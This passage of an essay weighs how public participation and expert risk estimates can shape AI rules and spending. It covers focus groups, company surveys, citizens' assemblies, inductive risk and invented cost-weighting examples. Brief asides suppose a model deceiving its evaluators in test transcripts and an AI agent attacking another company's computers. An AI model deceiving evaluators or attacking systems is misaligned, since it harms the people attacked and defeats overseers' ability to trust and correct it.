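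The participants read sample conversations with a chatbot, rated how appropriate its answers were, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. In one sample, a chatbot told an applicant from rural Southeast Asia that a scholarship was likely, then took this back on the grounds that someone with five years' experience as an engineer was no longer "underprivileged". One participant objected that such an answer could discourage a person from going into higher education at all.

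Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said. Bergman and colleagues then compared them with rules that developers had written for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Some rules fit more than one category, but the emphasis clearly differs:

| Type of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
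|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Be humble, without making assumptions | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Be factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Avoid harm, harassment and threats | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |

Developers wrote more rules about what a chatbot must not say, while the focus groups wanted it to be fair, useful and less confident. People from disadvantaged groups evidently want more from AI than protection from insults. The focus groups' impartiality rules also resemble those of the 1,002 Americans in Anthropic's trial, so the wish for impartiality may not be limited to marginalised groups.

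Existential risk never came up in the focus groups, although Claude's constitution mentions it. The researchers had chosen conversations about harmful speech towards the participants' own communities, and the moderator kept people on that topic, so its absence doesn't show that participants didn't care about it. *CALMA* (2025) observes that participants judged samples the researchers had selected, on themes fixed in advance. Outside experts on abusive speech had supplied those themes, and the first group from each community could suggest missing ones, but only for more conversations of the same kind.

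The study produced a list of rules that DeepMind did not have to adopt, and it did not change a product. This was also consultation, although participants could explain their views far better than people who only click "agree" or "disagree".

### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow" (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only how models behave, although OpenAI acknowledged that rules on the models' use and economic effects might also benefit from democratic oversight. The grants drew nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

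The grants funded methods more than decisions. One team, Collective Dialogues, combined AI tools with expert curation and a final public vote, and found that people trusted the process more when it included such human steps. Rappler reports that 85 percent of its participants supported a clause calling for regular updates to whatever policy they chose. Participants also became more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. That is encouraging, but agreeing to update a policy settles very little about what the policy should say.

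For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to review between 5 and 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

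OpenAI had already trained the model that did the ranking on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. All the participants had to read English, which excluded most of the world.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company argued that people who judge one conversation at a time can't see every danger, such as the risk that a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate voters on a large scale. That is a good reason for experts to check the public's proposals, but it doesn't explain why the company should make the final decision. OpenAI also admitted that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

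Through both the grants and the survey, OpenAI consulted people about a product whose purpose it had already fixed. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such methods "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but ranking four answers to a prompt gives people far less control than that.

### Assemblies and community forums

A *citizens' assembly* gives people chosen by lot several days to hear evidence and argue before they make recommendations. In early 2024, 60 Belgians met over three weekends to discuss AI policy during their country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a larger and shorter community forum, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta's participants discussed features of a product, while the Belgians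 could consider policy as a whole. Neither group's conclusions were binding. The Collective Intelligence Project has also taken on broader questions. Its *Alignment Assemblies* describes one assembly on how Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes licences for sharing creative work, should respond when companies train AI on that work.

None of the company trials used deliberation of this kind to find out how people rank bias against catastrophe.

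### Is participation unpaid labour, or a cover?

The best-known criticism is older than all of these trials. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argued that huge numbers of people already take part in machine learning without being asked. Photographers and Wikipedia's writers supply training data, and web users label images when they prove they are not robots. Companies profit from this work, mostly without paying for it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay those who agree.

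Members of the STELA focus groups earned $75 an hour, so the complaint about pay doesn't apply to them. It applies much better to the models they discussed, which were trained on text that other people had written without pay.

Sloane and colleagues also warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people to make its plans look legitimate. Some cities require workshops with residents before approving a building project, but the experts may then disregard what residents say. AI companies could use a survey of 1,000 people in the same way. One sign of a sham is that participants couldn't have said anything against the organiser's interests, and CIP's removal of the statement against AI fits that description. But Anthropic's partners and OpenAI both published the public's responses, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the companies did. An organisation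 that only wanted to look legitimate would have little reason to make that comparison so easy.

Huang and colleagues defend their method by arguing that every participant had an equal chance to vote and speak, which can make a process fair even for people who dislike the result. They also list the subjective decisions they made, such as where to set the cut-off. But an equal chance to vote and speak doesn't put participants on an equal footing with the company.

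Birhane and colleagues doubt that participation can do everything its supporters hope for, though they don't reject it. They recall that in the 1920s British officials ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, which made it look as if Africans had consented to colonial rule. Consultations also tend to miss the worst off, who may lack the time, literacy or contacts to join. Above all, they argue that a process run by a private company can't replace democratic government, because participants join by invitation and lack the kind of right that citizens have to hold lawmakers to account.

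Six of the seven people who wrote this critique worked for Google or DeepMind, and three of them, William Isaac, Iason Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed, later helped run the STELA focus groups. The STELA paper repeats the warning that participation can mainly benefit the developer. It responds that discussion, unlike polls and votes, lets people give reasons. Hearing those reasons gives a company better information but doesn't reduce its power over what happens next.

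### Communities that kept control

Birhane and colleagues also describe projects much higher on the ladder. In one, Masakhane, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online to develop translation software for African languages. They set their own goal, voted on their meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 benchmarks covering 39 African languages. But once they shared their data, a company could use it to improve a commercial product without giving anything back.

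Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against this. Over ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Like the previous project, theirs reached citizen control, and they kept it by refusing to let companies have the recordings and insisting that Māori people build any resulting technology and benefit from it first.

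The Māori community had the power to refuse because it owned something developers wanted. Benefit claimants are in a weaker position because the agency holds the records and can run its program without their help. They would need a law or a court to give them the same power.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to govern

Masakhane and the Māori speakers each had a definite community and task. Suresh and colleagues argue that *foundation models*, general-purpose models that other developers adapt for many uses, have neither. They describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected people can shape such a model.

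The first is that a handful of companies own and control the largest models. They answer mainly to their shareholders and often have no legal liability for what happens when others use their products, so they have little reason to share decisions with communities. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which found a gap between official guidance and current practice, cites 26 organisations that want participation to redistribute power over AI design.

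The second reason would remain even if a government or a charity owned the models. People know most about their own surroundings, but a model meant for everyone needs rules that apply everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about how a tutoring program would affect her class, but her experience is of little use in deciding whether a chatbot should prioritize respect or clear intentions.

Suresh and colleagues therefore want most participation to take place closer to where people use AI. Patient organisations, for example, could pool recordings of different dialects and accents to improve a program that transcribes medical appointments, and check it for known biases in how doctors assess pain. Each hospital's patients and staff could then decide whether to use it. These examples are hypothetical, but researchers have begun to do some of this work. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025)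 describes Samiksha, a method that combines data gathered by community members with the views of medical experts to test health chatbots.

Local participation of this kind could give benefit claimants a say over a fraud-detection program if the agency could not deploy it until they approved, but it would do much less about catastrophic risk. A model that can attack power grids has that ability before any hospital or newsroom adapts it, and patients who reject a transcription tool do not change the model underneath it. Giving the public a say over that model would require a body with a much wider membership, such as the global citizens' assembly that the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed.

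## How can expert estimates and public values be combined?

The usual compromise is for experts to estimate how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, while the public or its elected representatives decide how much each kind of damage matters. Specialists can estimate how likely a model is to attack a power grid, which a citizens' assembly can't do on its own, but they have no special authority to decide how bad such an attack would be compared with 10,000 lost incomes.

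### Where the compromise comes from

American regulators worked in roughly this way from the 1980s. In a 1983 handbook known as the "Red Book", the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, advised them to identify a hazard, estimate how much harm each dose does and how much people are exposed to, and combine the results in a summary that officials would use to make a decision. According to the Red Book, writing the summary took hardly any judgement.

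The National Research Council had changed its position by 1996, when its report *Understanding Risk* called the Red Book's view "seriously deficient" and rejected the idea that experts should finish their analysis before citizens get involved. Its committee wanted affected people to take part from the start, in defining the problem, but not for every decision. Airline safety, for example, has improved for decades and the public has trusted the institutions in charge of it, even though few passengers understand aircraft. The committee was mainly concerned with a small number of important decisions, such as where to put radioactive waste, in which people disagree about the science, the fairness of the process or the basic goals. People disagree about all three in the case of advanced AI.

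The philosopher Philip Kitcher applied a similar division of labour to science as a whole. He calls science *well-ordered* when it satisfies the preferences of its society's citizens, according to the definition quoted in Concept Cartography's *well-ordered science*. By this he means what people would choose to study after an imagined discussion, rather than what citizens already prefer. The participants would represent every affected perspective, learn the relevant science from scientists and engage with one another. *Science in a Democratic Society*, a review of his 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he wants people to defer to scientific experts where appropriate but thinks nobody is an expert on value judgements.

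Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* describes Kitcher's ideal as a middle way between "elitism" and "vulgar democracy", in which science policy follows what citizens want. The reviewer complains that Kitcher avoids the most plausible versions of both. Nobody can know how Kitcher's imaginary discussion would end, so a funder can't check a real budget against it. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher hasn't justified measuring science by this ideal at all. A funder can still use the ideal to spot obvious faults without knowing what ideal citizens would have decided. For example, a panel on fraud detection might include no claimants, or a survey might ask people about AI without telling them anything about it.

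### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator measures two harms on the same scale. Biased refusals of benefits are certain to continue and will cause 1,000 units of harm over the next few years, all of it to the poorest tenth of the population. A catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in the same period and would cause 200,000 units of harm, spread evenly over everyone. The catastrophe's expected harm is 2,000 units (1 percent of 200,000), so it ranks above the biased refusals.

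If the public decides that harm to the poorest tenth should count triple, the refusals count as 3,000 units of harm. A tenth of the catastrophe's expected harm, 200 units, also falls on the poorest, so its total rises to 1,800 + (3 × 200) = 2,400, and the refusals rank first. If the experts then conclude from new tests that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, its expected harm doubles to 4,800 units and it ranks first again.

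| Chance of catastrophe | Weight on harm to the poorest tenth | Refusals | Catastrophe | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Catastrophe |
| 1% | 3 | 3,000 | 2,400 | Refusals |
| 2% | 3 | 3,000 | 4,800 | Catastrophe |

Neither the experts nor the public can settle the order alone. At a 1 percent chance, the refusals rank first if the weight is above 2.25, but at 2 percent the weight must be above 6. Weights of 3 and 4 give the same result at either probability, so arguing over which to use would be a waste of time.

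But the largest problem isn't always the best one to spend money on. Suppose the same grant could prevent 10 percent of the refusals or remove 1 percent of the catastrophe risk, lowering it from 2 percent to 1.98 percent. Spending it on the refusals would prevent 300 weighted units of harm, compared with 48 for the catastrophe. Even without the extra weight, the refusals would be the better purchase, by 100 units to 40. With the weight, the catastrophe would be the better purchase only if the grant removed more than 6.25 percent of the risk. People argue far less about how much of a problem the money would fix than about the probability or the weight, but it can matter more than either.

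The numbers would have to come from different people:

- The *number of wrongful refusals* comes from the agency's records, and claimants can tell auditors where to look.
- The *damage from each refusal* comes from claimants, their advisers and economists. Someone must also decide how many units a lost home is worth.
- The *chance of catastrophe* comes from people who test models, together with specialists in infrastructure, security and politics.
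- The *damage from a catastrophe* comes from epidemiologists, engineers and economists, but they can't say how many units a death is worth.
- The *triple weight* comes from the public or its representatives.
- The *share of each harm that a grant would remove* comes mostly from people who hope to receive the grant, so somebody else should check it.

Two of these items require a common unit of harm, as the Delphi study of AI risk specialists did, so they mix facts and values.

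### When is the evidence good enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even scientists' own part of the work requires value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so before accepting one, a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

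A simple calculation shows how costs affect the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of holding back a safe model and D the cost of releasing a dangerous one. A regulator who wants to keep the expected cost low should hold the model back when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose holding back a safe model does 10 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 990. To minimize expected harm, the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model does only 90 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Two engineers could agree that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether to call it "safe", because they weigh the two harms differently.

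Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to others. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe couldn't serve both. On Jeffrey's view, the engineer should say "5 percent" and let the minister apply the threshold.

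Rudner had anticipated this reply. Before scientists can report a probability of 5 percent, they have to accept that 5 percent is the right figure, which again means deciding that they have enough evidence. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas strengthened his argument by looking at choices scientists make much earlier in their work. Her main example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, caused liver tumours in rats. Experts who examined the same liver slides at different times reached different tumour counts. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk that people will stay exposed to a poison.

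Researchers also had to decide how to extrapolate from large doses to small ones. The National Research Council notes that a form of dioxin ranks among the most carcinogenic chemicals under one common assumption, but appears far less dangerous under a different assumption applied to the same data.

People who test AI models face similar choices. An evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model's false answer in a transcript was deception or a mistake. If counting the doubtful transcripts as deception raised the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent, the evaluator would have reversed the weighted ranking without anyone consulting the public.

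*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition program Rekognition that also concerned how much evidence is enough. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the program to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. The program wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. The threshold is the score at which the program reports a match, so lowering it produces more false matches and raising it misses more real ones. Engineers can measure both kinds of error at every threshold, but those measurements can't determine how many innocent people it is acceptable for the police to stop in order to catch one more suspect.

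The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the division of labour in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until nobody can reasonably doubt them, as climate scientists do when they report ranges and levels of confidence. The evaluator could say that the chance is "between 1 and 2 percent, depending on how one counts the doubtful transcripts". If that statement is beyond reasonable doubt, the evaluator can make it without considering the consequences of a mistake.

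In the invented example, hedging works quite well because the regulator could act without waiting for a more exact estimate. The weighted harm from the catastrophe would lie between 2,400 and 4,800 units, so it could rank above or below the refusals, which cause 3,000. But the regulator would still do more good by spending the grant on the refusals, where it would prevent 300 units of harm instead of between 24 and 48.

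Real estimates can be much further apart. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists gave estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent. With that range, the weighted loss from the catastrophe in the example would be between 912 and 7,200 units. Experts can widen a range until everyone accepts it, but it may then be useless to a minister, and deciding which doubts are reasonable enough to include also takes judgement. Jeffrey's and Betz's advice is still worth following, because experts who report probabilities, ranges and the doubtful choices behind them leave more of the decision to other people than experts who just call a model safe. Since no report can list every such choice, citizens should at least be able to question the ones that would change the result.

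### Choosing what to estimate

An accurate estimate is of little use if it answers the wrong question. The National Research Council describes a plan to build a soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, mostly low-income African Americans. Chester already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator and a plant for treating infectious material. State officials offered to estimate the extra health risk from the new plant. Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study all the city's pollution sources together. The wider study could cover what the state's would have missed, such as how the pollutants interact and whether people already in poor health would suffer more.

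Engineers might find that a fraud-detection program wrongs only a few claimants in a hundred, but those claimants' families may also face automated checks by a lender, a landlord and an employer. Someone has to decide whether to study the one program or all the checks together, and the families have a better idea than the engineers of what a study of one program would leave out.

The timing of an estimate can matter as much as its subject. In East Liverpool, Ohio, opponents of a hazardous waste incinerator complained that the definitive risk analysis would not come until after test burns. They feared that by then too much money would have been spent for the government to refuse the project, whatever the analysis found. A regulator who first sees an AI model after a company has paid to train it is in a similar position.

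### Mixed panels

In 1992 California began ranking its environmental risks to decide which to deal with first. At participants' request, the organisers created an environmental justice committee, which argued that a ranking by risk gave too little weight to community participation, pollution prevention and the unequal burdens on some communities. The project responded by paying more attention to how risks to health and welfare fell on different groups. The National Research Council reports that this satisfied some people and alarmed others. A panel of engineers, social scientists and benefit claimants could examine how the risks of AI fall on different groups. If the experts estimated the loss from the catastrophe at 2,000 units and the loss from the refusals at 1,000, the claimants could ask who would bear each loss.

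The council also reported a recommendation that agencies involve both stakeholders and technical experts when they build a model for ranking hazardous waste sites (National Research Council). It acknowledged that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success.

To judge an advanced model, members of a mixed panel need test results that companies keep private. If a claimant signs a confidentiality agreement to see them, she can't tell other claimants what she has learned, so they can't judge whether she represented them well. Dobbe and colleagues want formal channels for dissent while a system is being designed, tested and introduced. A panel could publish a minority opinion without the confidential details, but outsiders would have to take much of it on trust.

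A standing panel could meet within days of an incident because its members would already know the subject. That would still be too slow for deciding whether to shut down an agent that was attacking another company's computers. The members might also become less like the people they were supposed to represent as they grew more familiar with the technology and the officials.

### Reserved budgets

Another design avoids the need for a common scale. A legislature could reserve 40 percent of a research budget for harms that AI already causes, 40 percent for catastrophic risks, and 20 percent for the best proposals of either kind. Specialists would mostly compare one benefits program with another, or one test for dangerous capabilities with another, which is easier than comparing lost income with a small chance of extinction.

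Dividing the money can make sense even if every number in the invented example is right. The first grant might prevent 10 percent of the refusals because it pays to correct the most obvious faults. If a second grant prevented only another 1 percent, it would save 30 weighted units. Spending it on reducing the catastrophe risk could save 48, so the second grant should go there instead.

But someone has to choose the shares, which reopens the dispute over who should set priorities. Fixed shares are also hard to adjust when the evidence changes. If new tests raised the estimated chance of catastrophe from 2 to 20 percent, officials couldn't move the reserved money until the legislature voted again. Many projects, such as research on explaining a model's decisions, fit both categories, so applicants would learn to describe them in whichever way suited the larger fund. A budget also can't settle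 a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company may release a model openly.

Secrecy causes fewer problems here, since a government can publish the size of each share without revealing confidential research. The public would know how much the government was spending on catastrophic risks but not whether the confidential projects were any good.

### Citizens' assemblies with expert witnesses

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post of August 2026, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It argues that they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because they take too long, lack specialised knowledge and might spread dangerous information. Officials have to choose the response in an emergency, but an assembly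 could help set limits in advance on what they may do.

For example, an assembly could decide that companies must hold back any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Evaluators with access to confidential results could then apply the rule within days, and a later assembly could review how they applied it. The evaluators would still have to decide how to count doubtful transcripts, so the review should cover those decisions as well as the final percentages.

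Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a permanent body with a narrower task. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies and research organisations could submit proposed constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would evaluate how models trained on each constitution performed but would not make the choice. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts that required it.

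The citizens on Frazier's council would have more power than the participants in any of the company trials, because companies would lose business by ignoring them. But experts from government and industry would prepare their training, and the centre would check candidate constitutions for undue risks before the council chose one. Deciding which risks are "undue" is the sort of value judgement Rudner described. To keep pace with AI development, the centre could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. However, the council would decide how models behave, not which harms governments should spend money on reducing.

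Citizens' assemblies depend on whoever selects their witnesses. DemNext, which promotes such assemblies, warns in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that expertise about AI is concentrated in a handful of private companies. An assembly could also invite critics, but they often couldn't check what the companies' witnesses said. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that random selection and deliberation already dominate research on AI and democracy, some of it funded by AI companies, and calls for a broader agenda.

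Holding an assembly too early is also risky. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that decided air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments might have cited that decision for decades. Any assembly on AI should therefore have a set date for another assembly to reconsider its conclusions.

### Landemore's proposal

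In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, Hélène Landemore wrote that the best method would be years of meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but that there might not be time. She proposed starting with an online consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use. AI models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People from around the world would then discuss and correct the draft online, and local, national and global assemblies would revise or replace it if time allowed.

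The companies can reach people quickly. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. But the plan would start with the companies whose conduct is in dispute, and Landemore admits several weaknesses. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, and the models that summarise their answers aren't neutral. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, but that would be little help against near-term dangers.

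On 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Landemore (2026) published her next essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The essay is about trust between rivals, and compares the AI race to a *stag hunt*. In this game theory problem, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare. Landemore and Tang think that companies and governments are in the same position. They would all prefer a shared slowdown, but each fears that its rivals would race ahead.

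A hypothetical example shows why trust would matter. Suppose a company gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races regardless of what its rival does, and nothing if it slows down alone. The company should slow down if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. Better information about its rival could therefore change its decision without any threat of punishment.

Landemore and Tang say this kind of assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies would engage them and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators couldn't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

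The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better to race no matter how much it trusted its rival, and no witness could change that. Trump's claim that whoever wins super intelligence wins suggests that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang could reply that he underestimates the danger to the winner, but an assembly can't resolve that disagreement about the chance of catastrophe without experts.

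Secrecy is the harder problem for an international assembly. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to show their most sensitive systems to randomly chosen foreigners, so the assembly would have to rely on inspectors with access. It could still question the inspectors in public and publish any refusal to answer. But if a government already distrusted the inspectors, the assembly's trust in them would give it little reason to slow down.
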